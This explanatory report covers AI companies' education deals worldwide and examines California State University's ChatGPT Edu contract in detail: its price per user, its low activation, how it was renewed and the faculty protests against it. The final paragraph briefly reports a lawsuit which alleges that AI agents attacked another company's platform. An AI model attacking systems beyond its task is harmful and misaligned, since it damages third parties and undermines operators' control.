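# AI company partnerships with education systems and their long-run influence

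## What the agreements are and who has signed them

In partnerships with education systems, AI companies agree to supply their products, and often training or research money, to universities, schools or education ministries. The product is usually a chatbot, a program that answers questions and drafts text or code. OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, released a version of it for universities in May 2024. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic (the maker of the chatbot Claude) and xAI (the maker of Grok) have since made their own offers, and public bodies in more than a dozen countries have signed with at least one of these companies. Schools often pay nothing, or far less than an individual subscriber would.

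The effects of these agreements may outlast the contracts. A pupil who learns to write and revise with one company's assistant may go on using it as an adult, and a ministry that builds its logins and teacher training around that assistant may find it expensive to leave. The oldest campus contracts date from 2024 and the national ones from 2025 or 2026, so no class of children has yet gone all the way through school under one. But the terms and some of the numbers are public, and they differ a good deal between agreements.

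### What the education version adds

Anyone with an email address can open a ChatGPT account, and many students already have one. These accounts involve only the user and the company. An education licence is a contract, paid or free, that gives an institution's members accounts on an education version of a chatbot. The institution holds the contract, decides who gets an account and can close it again. In Armenia's state schools, for example, a user signs in to an existing personal account on the education system's own platform and presses an OpenAI button to reach the ChatGPT account that belongs to the school, according to PAN.am's *Armenian public schools gain access to ChatGPT Edu* (2026).

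Greek schools are piloting ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's education version of ChatGPT. The Onassis Foundation, the charity that runs the pilot, describes a service that has no advertising, complies with the EU's data protection regulation, and gives the education ministry administrative controls. In *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more U.S. school districts* (2026), OpenAI commits not to train its models, by default, on what staff share in a school workspace. It also offers district leaders a managed workspace in which different roles have different permissions.

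Suppliers also advertise study modes. In OpenAI's, ChatGPT asks the student guiding questions and works through a problem in steps before it gives an answer. OpenAI released study mode to consumer accounts in July 2025, before it reached ChatGPT Edu, which weakens the case for buying an education licence to get it. The company also advertises access to its latest models, but individuals can pay for the same ones. A school mainly gains control over accounts and a contract about data, along with better models than free accounts would give its pupils.

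### Who signs, and what each side wants

The company's signatories tend to come from public affairs and sales. According to the announcement of "OpenAI for Greece" (OpenAI, 2025), the company was represented in the September 2025 agreement by Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, and Kevin Mills, its head of education and government go-to-market, or sales. The prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, and several of his ministers represented Greece. Elsewhere the public party is an education ministry, a school district or a single university, and in Italy it is the conference of university rectors. A third party often joins, such as the Onassis Foundation in Greece or, in Armenia, Firebird, a company with plans for large-scale computing infrastructure there.

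OpenAI says it supplies schools to close a "capability overhang", its name for the gap between what AI tools can do and what people do with them. *Introducing OpenAI's Education for Countries* (OpenAI, 2026) calls education systems a critical route for closing it. OpenAI makes the same case to American universities, noting that one in three college-aged adults in the United States uses ChatGPT regularly but few use it to its full potential. The company does not present this as a commercial aim, but closing the gap means more people using its product for more things, and a school can bring in an entire age group at once.

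Governments mostly justify these agreements by pointing out that students already use AI. According to iefimerida's *Greece Partners with OpenAI to Bring AI Tools to Public Schools*, Mitsotakis said that students already rely on tools like ChatGPT and that the task was to integrate them "in ways that enhance learning". He also wanted to relieve teachers of paperwork. Survey figures support the claim about use. Park (2026), *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*, a Korean summary of a report that OpenAI published in November 2026, cites a poll by the think tank ThinkYoung of 5,000 pupils aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries. Some 79 per cent had used AI for homework or assignments, while 47 per cent said that someone had shown them how. This gap is a reason to teach pupils about AI, but not by itself a reason to contract with any particular company, since a teacher can give that guidance whichever chatbot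 the pupils use.

Other public bodies stress money and status. The Government of Jordan's *OpenAI Includes Jordan in the "Education for Countries" Initiative* describes the aim as preparing a workforce for the future labour market. In the Philippines, Benson Tan of the Far Eastern University Institute of Technology (FEU Tech) said in a press release that AI was "no longer an optional skill", as Sagcal reported in *FEU Tech partners with OpenAI* (2026). South Korea's education ministry is more concerned with fairness between students, as its plan to subsidise AI subscriptions shows.

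### The roster

Announcements usually come well before classroom use. In the table below, "announced" means that the parties have signed or promised something, "open" means that people can log in, and "in use" means that one of the parties has published a count or survey of users. Most of those counts come from the supplier. A dash means that the announcements don't include a price.

| Who receives the tool | Supplier | Date of agreement or offer | People covered | Price | Latest status |
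|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Campus licences** | | | | | |
| California State University | OpenAI | February 2025 | Students and staff of the whole system | Paid contract | In use |
| Northeastern University, US | Anthropic | April 2025 | About 50,000 students and staff | — | Announced |
| FEU Tech, Philippines | OpenAI | June 2026 | All students, faculty and staff | — | Announced |
| South Korean universities | Not tied to one | December 2026 | Students at universities that join; 167 interested | About 20 billion won from the state, plus the universities' share | Announced for March 2027 |
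| **National agreements** | | | | | |
| Estonia | OpenAI | 2025 | Over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers | — | In use |
| Greece | OpenAI | September 2025 | 20 schools, about 400 teachers, over 2,000 students | — | Pilot in use |
| Jordan | OpenAI | January 2026 | Over 1 million students and 100,000 teachers have "engaged" | — | In use |
| Kazakhstan | OpenAI | January 2026 | 84,000 educators trained, 44,000 active | — | In use by educators |
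| Slovakia | OpenAI | January 2026 | University educators surveyed; no total | — | In use at universities |
| Italy's rectors, Trinidad and Tobago, UAE | OpenAI | January 2026 | No figures in OpenAI's May update | — | Announced |
| Singapore | OpenAI, among others | May 2026 | Projects with the ministry; teacher workshops | — | Support under way |
| Armenia | OpenAI, through Firebird | May 2026 | 50,000 subscriptions at first | About $700,000 from Firebird | Open to schools since September 2026 |
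| Azerbaijan | OpenAI | September 2026 | Three-year memorandum | — | Announced |
| Iceland | Anthropic | November 2025 | Hundreds of teachers | — | Pilot announced |
| Rwanda | Anthropic | November 2025, February 2026 | Up to 2,000 teachers at first | — | Announced |
| El Salvador | xAI | December 2025 | Over 1 million pupils planned | — | Announced |
| **Free offers** | | | | | |
| ChatGPT for Teachers, US | OpenAI | November 2025 | Over 300,000 staff in partner districts | Free to June 2028 | In use |
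| Google AI Pro for students | Google | August 2025 | Adult students in five countries | Free for 12 months | Announced |
| Microsoft 365 with Copilot | Microsoft | September 2025 | US college students | Free for 12 months | Announced |
| **Research grants** | | | | | |
| NextGenAI | OpenAI | March 2025 | 15 research institutions | $50 million in grants, computing and access | Announced |
| Study of AI in Ukrainian schools | OpenAI | By June 2026 | National study | — | Announced |

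### Campus licences

The simplest agreement is a campus licence, in which a university signs and its members get accounts. OpenAI named Harvard and Oxford among the early adopters of ChatGPT Edu, and California State University, the largest public university system in the United States, later signed for all its students and staff. Anthropic launched an education version of Claude in April 2025 with Northeastern University, the London School of Economics and Champlain College as its first partners.

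The FEU Tech agreement covers more than accounts. Sagcal reported that the institute will add OpenAI's tools to its engineering, computing and multimedia programmes, send students to OpenAI workshops, and develop an AI tutor and a platform for assessing AI skills. It also plans to hand some administrative work to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A university that had rebuilt its courses and office routines around one supplier would find it harder to leave than one that had only bought accounts, which it could cancel at the end of a term.

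South Korea's education ministry will give universities around 20 billion won ($15.1 million) in 2027 to subsidise students' subscriptions to paid AI services, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to provide free access to paid versions of generative AI services* (2026). Universities will also contribute their own money, and small private universities outside the capital region will get larger subsidies. The stated aim is to give students access to the better tools regardless of their finances. The programme starts in March, and 167 universities have so far only expressed interest. Unlike most national agreements, which begin with one company, the programme funds a category of product.

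Chinese universities can use models from DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, without buying a licence, because DeepSeek publishes the models' trained parameters and anyone with enough computing power can run them. Reuters reported in February 2025 that Shenzhen University and Zhejiang University had started courses based on these models. If a university runs a model on its own servers, DeepSeek cannot cut off access or see what students type, though the model still behaves as DeepSeek trained it to.

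### National agreements

A national agreement is a deal between an AI company and a government or national body that covers schools or universities across a country. OpenAI has the largest set, through its Education for Countries programme, announced in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The first members were Estonia, Greece, the Italian rectors' conference, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United Arab Emirates. The package includes ChatGPT Edu, teacher training and certificates, and joint research into whether pupils learn more. OpenAI said that the rollout would begin with teachers, that university students could already use the tool, and that secondary pupils would start in small pilots.

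An outsider can learn little about use from a country's membership in OpenAI's Education for Countries. *The next phase of OpenAI's Education for Countries* (OpenAI, 2026) reviewed the first cohort four months later and gave figures for only five of the eight members: Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan and Slovakia. Those figures measure different things. In Kazakhstan, over 84,000 educators had completed training, and 44,000 active ones had sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month. That is about 34 prompts per active educator, or a little over one a day, which suggests that many people were trying the tool and few were relying on it heavily. In Slovakia, more than nine in ten educators in an early university survey reported higher productivity, and they estimated that they saved around five hours a week. OpenAI published neither the number of respondents nor any measurement to check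 these estimates against. *Rezort školstva rozvíja spoluprácu s OpenAI v oblasti vzdelávania* (Teraz.sk, 2026) reported that in September the Slovak ministry was still speaking of developing the cooperation, with practical benefit to schools, teachers and pupils as the shared aim.

Singapore, whose education ministry uses tools from several suppliers, joined in May 2026. OpenAI runs workshops for teachers there and supports applications that the ministry and the government's technology agency build themselves, such as ones that help pupils practise their mother tongues.

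OpenAI promised in January, and again in May, to name a second cohort later in 2026, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. Countries have instead signed individually. Armenia signed at the end of May, and in September Azerbaijan's education ministry signed a three-year memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent that usually binds neither side (APA, *Azerbaijan's Ministry of Science and Education, OpenAI sign memorandum*, 2026). OpenAI's agreement with Chile, announced in November 2026, covers public administration, civil servants' skills and start-ups rather than schools, and has the support of a US Department of Commerce programme for exporting American AI.

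**Greece.** The Greek agreement is the best-documented example of the gap between signing an agreement and putting it into practice in classrooms. The memorandum, dated 5 September 2025, made the Onassis Foundation and local partners responsible for the day-to-day running of a pilot, while OpenAI agreed to help design the teacher training and provide technical support. A task force from the prime minister's office, the education ministry and the foundation oversees the work, so the foundation helps to supervise a pilot that it also runs.

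According to Greek Reporter's *Greece Launches "AI in Schools" Program to Bring ChatGPT Edu Into Classrooms* (2025), teachers were to start in December 2025 and students in March 2026. OpenAI's May 2026 review gave no classroom figures for Greece and reported only that a start-up accelerator had chosen 21 firms from 240 applicants. In July, Tom Duff Gordon, who heads OpenAI's policy work for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told a conference that the pilot was running in 20 schools across 10 regions, with about 400 teachers and more than 2,000 students, as Politis' *Πρωτιά της Ελλάδας στην Ευρώπη για τη χρήση AI από νέους* (2026) reported. He added that the first data showed high acceptance, but if the students began on schedule, they had used the tool for only a few months. Acceptance also doesn't show that students learned more, and according to Park's summary, OpenAI itself says that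 account activation, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of a learning effect.

The choice of schools also limits what can be learned from the pilot. OpenAI had said that the selection would reflect "regional and socio-economic diversity", but according to Parapolitika the 20 schools were 14 model and experimental high schools and six public Onassis schools. Some Greek reports place the pilot in lower-secondary schools, but OpenAI's announcement specified upper-secondary ones. Model and experimental schools are a small group of state schools with their own admission rules, and Aristea Fotopoulou, an academic critic of the agreement, describes the Onassis schools as selective. Good results there would be weak evidence of how the programme would work in ordinary schools with fewer resources and less supervision. The ministry nevertheless intends to extend the programme nationwide if it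 judges the pilot a success.

In May 2026, after the programme had started, two ministries issued a joint decision setting conditions for AI in secondary education. Park summarises it from OpenAI's account. Schools take part voluntarily, and only with trained teachers in charge. They must assess the privacy risks beforehand and appoint an AI coordinator. The decision forbids fully automated grading and the profiling of pupils or teachers.

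Critics in Greece object to both the method and the partner. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The experiment* reported fears among some students and teachers that algorithms would end up doing the thinking. Fotopoulou, in *Who gets to build the AI-powered classroom*, places the agreement in what her title calls a new Cold War. She also notes that the announcement got little attention in Greek media, where political and economic scandals and femicides dominate the news. Good test results from the pilot would not answer her question of who gets to build a public service.

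Jordan has by far the largest user count in the programme. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that over one million students and more than 100,000 teachers had "engaged" with Siraj, an AI education assistant. Siraj is part of a wider national initiative, led by Jordan's National Council for Future Technology, to bring AI tools into use across public services. Pupils therefore use the technology as a state service with an Arabic name, not as ChatGPT. This may affect their later habits, since using Siraj does not necessarily teach them to prefer an OpenAI product, though the ministry may still depend on one.

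"Engaged" could describe a pupil who uses the assistant every evening or one who opened it once in class. OpenAI did not report weekly users, session length or how many pupils returned, so the million is best read as a measure of reach. It does show that a government can quickly put an assistant in front of a large share of a school population when it controls the distribution channel.

**Armenia.** The Armenian agreement moved fastest from signature to access. Education minister Zhanna Andreasyan and Firebird's co-founder Alexander Yesayan signed it in Yerevan on 29 May 2026, with OpenAI's representative joining remotely. ARKA's *Large-Scale Collaboration* (2026) reported that the first phase provides 50,000 subscriptions for grades 10 to 12 and universities, and that the minister expects the number to grow. By 18 September, PAN.am had reported that state schools had access and that guidelines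 existed for principals, their deputies, heads of subject associations and teachers. Reports that month did not give the number of accounts opened, so Armenia has access but not yet documented use.

Firebird put up about $700,000, or about $14 for each of the 50,000 subscriptions. The actual price is unknown because neither the length of the subscriptions nor OpenAI's own contribution is public. Firebird's Yesayan told ARKA that the government should go on financing the programme. Under this structure, a private company pays for the start, and the state takes over the running cost once schools are used to the service.

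Firebird has its own interests in the outcome. OpenAI's newsletter on the deal describes Firebird as providing computing power for Armenian research and as the founder of Firebird Labs, which plans to build five ventures a year in robotics, aerospace and life sciences. The agreement also promises Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to Armenia's engineers and researchers. Schools are the first step in a larger plan for trained students to work for and found companies that run on the partners' technology.

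**Agreements with other suppliers.** Anthropic's national agreements have started with teachers. In November 2025 it announced a pilot with Iceland's education ministry that offers Claude to several hundred teachers. In the same month it announced a partnership with Rwanda's government and the African training company ALX, which includes Chidi, a study companion built on Claude, and training for up to 2,000 Rwandan teachers. A three-year memorandum on health, education and other public services followed in February 2026. xAI's plan for El Salvador is aimed at pupils and would bring Grok to more than a million of them in over 5,000 state schools within two years. The two approaches carry different risks, because teachers can easily ignore a poor tool, while a tool that a ministry puts in every classroom reaches children whose parents may never have heard of the supplier.

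### Free offers to teachers and students

Free offers reach individuals with little or no negotiation. The largest in schools is ChatGPT for Teachers, which OpenAI introduced in the United States in November 2025 to nearly 150,000 teachers and staff. In August 2026 OpenAI added 55 school systems in 20 states, and it now counts more than 100 organisations in 30 states, with over 300,000 staff in total. Lora (2026), in *Baltimore City Public Schools sign on to ChatGPT for Teachers*, reported that Baltimore City was the only Maryland district in the new group. Only staff may use the product, and any verified schoolteacher in the country can have it free until June 2028, a year later than OpenAI first set.

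The price and a standard privacy agreement make it easy for a district to agree. OpenAI has signed the privacy agreement for 16 states, and a separate one for California, so a district can accept the existing terms without negotiating its own. The 300,000 figure counts people in partner districts, whether or not they have used the tool. OpenAI's analysis of messages from 1 January to 16 July 2026 found 1.9 million on time-saving tasks, including 900,000 about report cards and 800,000 about lesson planning. If they had all come from the original 150,000 staff, each would have sent an average of about 13 in six and a half months. The true average could be higher or lower, because OpenAI did not specify whose messages it counted and left out other uses, but the figure does not suggest that most teachers had come to depend on the tool.

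Google and Microsoft offer AI tools directly to students. In August 2025 Google offered adult students in the United States, Brazil, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea a free year of its paid AI plan, and committed $1 billion over three years to AI training and tools for American higher education. A month later Microsoft offered American college students a free year of its office software, including the assistant Copilot. Neither student offer requires an agreement with a university. The student accepts the terms, holds the account, and must pay or give up the plan when the year ends. Students may therefore use these products even if their university has bought a rival's licence.

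### Research grants

Companies also pay for research, some of it on their own products. OpenAI's NextGenAI programme began in March 2025 with $50 million in grants, computing and access for 15 institutions. OpenAI will also finance the first national study of how AI affects schooling in wartime, which Ukraine is preparing, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *OpenAI профінансує перше дослідження AI в українських школах*. A €500,000 OpenAI fund, described in the company's *The next chapter for AI in the EU*, funds work on children's safety online.

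Some research grants stand alone, but in the national agreements the research is part of the supply deal. OpenAI's May review describes the company's deployments as starting out as research partnerships, which use its own tools for measuring learning outcomes. The best known is a study of 20,000 Estonian students with the University of Tartu and Stanford. There is a good case for this arrangement, because a supplier can provide usage records that outside researchers could not otherwise obtain, and few ministries have budgeted for large studies. Yet the company then helps choose the instruments that will show whether its product works, after the ministry that asked for the study has already told teachers and parents that it will use the product. Control over publication, including whether researchers may report a poor result without the supplier's consent, therefore matters as much as the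 size of the grant.

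## Price, purchase and renewal at California State University

California State University (CSU) teaches about 470,000 students on 22 campuses and holds OpenAI's largest licence in higher education. Journalists and a former student obtained the contract and some of the planning papers through public records requests, so outsiders can examine this agreement more closely than most. The university paid $16.92 million for the first 18 months, and in May 2026 it confirmed it would pay $13 million a year for three more years.

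### A purchase without competing bids

Before the contract, a student's access to good AI tools depended on the campus and on money. In *Why did the CSU spend millions on ChatGPT amid a budget crisis?*, an interview with the Los Angeles public radio newsroom LAist, CSU's chief information officer, Ed Clark, said some campuses were negotiating their own deals while others could not afford to. The full version of ChatGPT cost an individual $20 a month. San Diego State had some evidence of the divide. People at San Diego State had signed up to ChatGPT with university email addresses, so the campus could see a wide gap between those who paid and those who did not, according to The Orion, Chico State's student newspaper.

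CSU bought access to ChatGPT through a no-bid contract, a public purchase made without competing offers. OpenAI's head of enterprise, Aliisa Rosenthal, and CSU's chief procurement officer, David Beaver, signed it on 17 January 2025, two weeks before OpenAI's offer was due to expire. On 4 February, OpenAI (2025) announced the deal as the "largest deployment of ChatGPT to date".

NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) drew on two internal documents about the purchase. A planning document from December 2024 called a possible partnership with OpenAI "a huge branding opp". The other, from 2025, gave officials answers to awkward questions. If asked about the lack of bids, they were to say that the deal was essential to CSU's AI strategy, and that research on various tools and suppliers had found OpenAI "uniquely positioned to meet our needs".

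The branding remark proves little on its own, though critics have made much of it, since a planner can list publicity among the benefits of a deal made for better reasons. Clark told NPR that the document showed CSU had chosen carefully, and that OpenAI was the most cost-effective option. The lack of competitive bidding is a more serious objection. CSU had evidently looked at other prices, but a supplier that is not bidding for a contract has little reason to offer its lowest price, and without a tender nobody outside the university could test the claim that only OpenAI could meet CSU's needs.

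Clark credited the low price to an argument about fairness. His team told suppliers that close to half of CSU's students are the first in their families to attend college, that one in 20 American graduates comes from CSU, and that one in ten Californian employees is a CSU graduate. He said that excluding these people would exclude a large part of the country. They are also a very large group of future customers, and it is unclear from the interview whether fairness or future business persuaded OpenAI.

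Most faculty did not know about the initiative until CSU announced it, according to Robin Averbeck, an organiser for the California Faculty Association, a union that represents 29,000 CSU employees. CSU told The Orion that it had consulted individual faculty members but not the union, because using AI is voluntary and so does not change anyone's terms of employment. Professors can choose whether to use the tool themselves but not whether their students receive it, which is why Averbeck argued that each department should decide whether its students get access.

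### What the money buys

The price per user follows from the order form attached to OpenAI's contract with the university, which divides the 18 months into two terms:

- From January to June 2025, CSU paid $1.92 million for 40,000 users. Dividing by 40,000 users and six months gives $8.00 per user per month.
- From July 2025 to June 2026, it paid $15 million for 500,000 users, or $2.50 per user per month.

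The renewal costs $13 million a year for 675,000 users, or about $1.60 per user per month. Two other public universities have since signed on comparable terms. Axios' *CU signs $2M OpenAI deal for ChatGPT access* (2026) reported in February that the University of Colorado had agreed to pay $2 million a year for up to 100,000 users. The University of California (UC), which includes Berkeley and UCLA and is separate from CSU, signed in November for $1.2 million a year, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). The table's head-count for UC comes from Faisal's *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), published in a less established outlet, so the last figure is rougher than the others.

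| Customer | Period | Users covered | Payment | Per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSU, first term | January to June 2025 | 40,000 | $1.92 million | $8.00 |
| CSU, second term | July 2025 to June 2026 | 500,000 | $15 million | $2.50 |
| CSU, renewal | July 2026 to mid-2029 | 675,000 | $13 million a year | $1.60 |
| University of Colorado | Three years from 2026 | Up to 100,000 | $2 million a year | $1.67 |
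| University of California | December 2026 to December 2027 | About 565,000 | $1.2 million | $0.18 |

CSU's price fell from $8.00 to $2.50 per user per month, but the cheaper licence was for a lesser product. The order form allows the university to "upgrade select End Users to standard ChatGPT Edu" for an extra $5.50 per user per month, which brings the total back to the first-term rate of $8.00. Most likely, OpenAI's price to CSU for the standard version never changed, and the saving came from accepting limits rather than from a discount for size. Upgrading all 500,000 users would have cost another $33 million a year.

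According to California State University's *ChatGPT Edu FAQ*, written in the spring of 2025, a user could send ten messages every five hours to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, before having to switch to a smaller model with no cap. The upgrade raised the cap to that of other universities. Ten messages is not many for a student revising an essay in one sitting. The limit also affected teachers, because custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that a teacher can set up for a particular course, ran only on GPT-4o. Students who used one for a problem set would have used their GPT-4o messages on it.

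The first 40,000 users may not have had the better version. The FAQ dates from the first term and mentions no exception for them. OpenAI could also open accounts early without charge, and Chico State's *ChatGPT Edu Frequently Asked Questions* says its rollout to all staff and state-supported students began in April 2025, before the second term. The real price per person in those first months may therefore have been below $8.00.

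The limits have changed as the models have. By March 2026 Chico State was telling users they could send 200 messages a week to GPT-5 Thinking, a slower model that reasons at length before it answers, and unlimited messages to the ordinary model. The contract also guarantees that CSU's access will never permanently fall below what is available to "ChatGPT Education customers", which is hard to reconcile with an order form that sells the standard version as an extra. The main agreement prevails where it conflicts with the order form, so CSU may have had a better claim to the standard version than its price implies.

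Falling prices may not mean that the same product is getting cheaper. According to the University of Connecticut's notice *Upcoming Changes to ChatGPT Edu Subscriptions*, OpenAI is moving ChatGPT Edu to a subscription plus usage charges. The base price will cover basic models and a few advanced features, but the Thinking and Pro models will require credits. CSU's published account of its renewal does not mention usage limits or credits. If similar charges apply there, the $1.60 buys less than the $2.50 did, and a campus that needs the advanced models will pay more than the headline price. The same shift might explain UC's low price.

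California does not want public bodies to buy "loss leaders", goods that a company sells below cost to win other business, and OpenAI certifies in the contract that it does not sell them in the state. The certificate is one of several routine declarations, including ones about child support and drug-free workplaces, and it does not show what CSU's accounts cost to run. That cost depends on how much people use the accounts, so a supplier can afford to charge a low price per licence if it expects many licences to go unused, as many did at CSU.

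### How many people use it

By September 2025 more than 140,000 people had activated their accounts by signing in for the first time, The Orion reported, or 28 per cent of the 500,000 licences. A year later *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026) reported, crediting the education news site EdSource, that roughly 47 per cent of staff and students had activated accounts. At that share, the $2.50 per licence becomes about $5.32 per activated account. On the September 2025 figure it was $8.93, more than the first term's rate, though students at some campuses had only just received their accounts.

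Activation tends to overstate use. In autumn 2025, CSU surveyed students and employees about which version of ChatGPT they used, and more than 94,000 answered. About 84 per cent of the students who answered used ChatGPT. According to NPR, only about a quarter of those used the university's version, or about 21 per cent of all student respondents, while the vast majority used the free one. If that proportion holds for the whole student body, CSU was paying about $12 a month for each student who used its version. That is below the $20 retail price, but the retail product did not have the limits of CSU's version.

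Employees were more likely than students to use the university's version of ChatGPT. According to California State University's summary of the survey, more than half of faculty and two-thirds of staff used ChatGPT through college accounts. But staff got their accounts first, and office workers have more reason than students to keep their work in a work account. The survey was also voluntary, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. If so, the true share of students using the university's version could be even lower.

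The Cal State Student Association said in its response to the initiative that many students did not know ChatGPT Edu was available to them. Others had a free account from before 2025 that served them well enough. So the contract has not yet made the university's version the default for most students, even though it costs them nothing. Most had already chosen ChatGPT, and the licence did not lead many of them to switch accounts.

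### Ways out of the contract

The first contract had no automatic renewal, so access would have stopped on 30 June 2026 if the two sides had done nothing. Clark told LAist that CSU had chosen an 18-month term because AI was changing so fast that something better might come along.

The order form also required OpenAI to keep the same fee per licence if both sides agreed to renew and CSU cut its licences by no more than half. CSU could therefore have asked for 250,000 licences at $2.50 a month each, or $7.5 million a year. That would have covered all of the roughly 235,000 accounts that people had activated, which were 47 per cent of 500,000. CSU instead took 675,000 licences for $13 million a year. The extra $5.5 million a year bought another 425,000 licences at about $1.08 a month each.

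Whether the larger contract was sensible depends on how many more people sign in. If the number stays near 235,000, CSU will pay about $4.61 a month per activated account, compared with $2.66 for the smaller purchase. If most of the 675,000 eligible people use it, the larger contract is a much better deal. The smaller purchase would also have forced CSU to decide who got a licence, which it had bought the product to avoid.

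The first contract was hard to leave during its 18 months. Either side could end it if the other breached its terms and did not fix the breach within 30 days, became insolvent or stopped trading. CSU could also leave in a few narrow cases, for example if an OpenAI update materially reduced what the service could do, or if the service failed the university's legal requirements on access for disabled users. It could also leave and owe nothing further if the state legislature did not appropriate money to continue the contract into a new fiscal year.

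The renewal is easier to leave. It runs for three years "with the option to cancel annually with advance notice", CSU spokesperson Amy Bentley-Smith said in LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*. The $39 million price reported in newspapers is therefore the most CSU will pay for these licences, and it has not yet committed to the full amount.

Individual users are worse off than the institution. When the contract ends, OpenAI must let CSU staff download university records. But San José State's user page, *ChatGPT Usage Eligibility*, states that nobody can export anything from a ChatGPT Edu account, and that accounts disappear without warning when a person stops being eligible. The university's general FAQ adds that the arrangements for users' data after 2029 are undefined. A student who has built up two years of notes and course chatbots in the account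 cannot export them, which is a good reason to keep them in a personal account.

### Why CSU renewed

California State University's *CSU AI FAQ* ranks legal and privacy protection for users first among the reasons for choosing OpenAI again, and continuity second. It then lists price, the expansion to 675,000 users with a free year after graduation, and the chance to explore further uses.

Privacy is a sound reason for CSU to buy a licence. The contract forbids OpenAI to train its models on what CSU's users write, and Nik Janos and Zach Justus, professors at Chico State, argued that the university's data would be less secure without such a product. But this does not by itself justify choosing OpenAI, since rival suppliers also sell education versions. According to the FAQ, OpenAI "provides the strongest security measures possible", but the FAQ does not compare it with other suppliers. The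 protection also covers only people who use the university's version, and according to the survey's figures, most students who used ChatGPT were not using that version.

Continuity is the reason for renewal most closely tied to lock-in, in which a customer stays with a supplier it would not choose afresh because leaving is too hard. According to the FAQ, people already used these tools in coursework, research and daily work, and a change would require them "to essentially start from scratch". In 2025 Clark had presented the short term as a way to stay free to move. Eighteen months later, the habits people had formed were the second most important reason to stay. A rival could still have won on price, so this doesn't show that CSU made a bad choice, but it does show that the difficulty of switching can influence a university's decision very quickly, even when fewer than half its people have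 opened an account.

The FAQ compares OpenAI's price of $1.60 per user per month with $8.00 from the closest rival, which campuses or users would have had to pay themselves. At $8.00, the $13 million would have bought licences for only about 135,000 people, fewer than had activated accounts by September 2025, so CSU would have paid more even if it had bought the rival's product only for people who were using OpenAI's. The comparison leaves out OpenAI's other customers. Colorado, with at most a sixth as many users, had obtained a price of $1.67 three months earlier, which suggests that by 2026 such prices were available to public universities in general and no longer depended much on CSU's size or bargaining.

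At CSU's first renewal, the price per licence fell by 36 per cent and the yearly bill by $2 million. Many critics of cheap education licences expect the price to rise once an institution depends on the product. One renewal is weak evidence against this, and CSU renewed while several suppliers were competing hard for universities and use was still modest. 2029 will be a better test, because some students will by then have had the tool for their whole degree.

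From July 2026, graduates can keep their accounts free for up to a year, which the university presents as help with entering the workforce. The first licence covered only current students and employees, and its 500,000 places were too few even for them, since they numbered about 533,000. The extra year helps people who are applying for jobs and can't afford a subscription. It also benefits OpenAI, because tens of thousands of people will start their first job with a tool they already know, at the university's expense. After that they will have to pay, use the free version or switch to something else. San José State graduates won't be able to take their old conversations with them unless OpenAI adds a way to export them.

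The five reasons for renewal do not include improved student learning. In 2025 Clark told LAist that a firm was developing measures of the initiative's results, including learning outcomes and environmental impact. The FAQ, published after the renewal, still lists measuring learning outcomes as a next step. CSU thus based its three-year renewal on adoption, price and advice, without yet knowing whether the product had helped students learn.

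### The dispute over renewal

The Generative AI Advisory Committee, made up of students, faculty and staff, recommended renewal unanimously, as did its three subcommittees. The recommendation deserves some weight, because the committee's members had time to look at the alternatives and the university says it consulted widely. But the unanimity is a little surprising given how sharply the question divided the campuses, and it may reflect who joins an AI committee as much as wider opinion.

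Opponents had delivered a petition in January 2026. By March it had more than 3,000 signatures, over 1,600 of them from CSU faculty, students and alumni, according to *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Over 250 of the CSU signatures came in the two days after OpenAI announced an agreement with the US Department of Defense, so some of the anger was about the company rather than the classroom. The petition called ChatGPT Edu "not designed, trained, or optimized for education". Martha Kenney, a San Francisco State professor who helped write it, said that a chatbot that lets students take shortcuts cheats them of an education.

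Clark replied that the petition did not reflect general opinion and pointed to the survey, in which most students and faculty reported some benefit from AI. The signatures amount to a small fraction of one per cent of the people CSU serves, including alumni. But NPR pointed out that the survey had no question about whether people agreed with spending millions on OpenAI, and many who found AI useful also doubted its value to education. The survey therefore doesn't show how people at CSU would have voted on the contract.

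The opponents' most concrete argument was about money. EdSource reported that CSU faced a $144 million budget cut for the academic year and that the state had put off a planned 5 per cent increase until 2027. Campuses were closing departments and proposing layoffs, and the system had begun to merge its Maritime Academy into another university. Kenney said that the technology was "not right for the CSU at this budget moment". CSU had chosen to pay for a product that more than half its people had not opened, and the yearly fee equals about 9 per cent of the budget cut. Cancelling would not have closed the gap, but it would have paid for many teaching posts.

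Supporters answered that not buying would have disadvantaged poorer students. Justus told NPR that without a university licence, the system would be "systematically advantaging students with more financial resources". This is the best argument for the contract, but it is weaker in practice so far than in principle, because equal access helps only the students who use it, and most had not. The bulk version could also create a new inequality, since a campus or department with money could buy its people the $5.50 upgrade while others stayed with the capped version.

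### Protest and a cheaper neighbour since September 2026

The dispute continued after the renewal, and on 20 October 2026 students at San Diego State protested and called on the system to cancel the contract (Hyson, 2026, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*). The contract has an annual cancellation option, so the system could meet their demand when the first contract year ends in the summer of 2027.

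A month later the University of California signed its own agreement, with the same dispute over process as at CSU. Susannah Scott, who chairs the Academic Council of UC's faculty senate, wrote that senate members had learned of the final decision one hour before the announcement. She said that faculty held differing views of the deal but shared a concern about how the university had reached it. LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) quoted the faculty's verdict, "unwise", in its headline. UC replied that its people already use AI and that the agreement gives them access on terms it has negotiated. The announcement came three days after California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to secure AI agents that attacked another company's platform in July.

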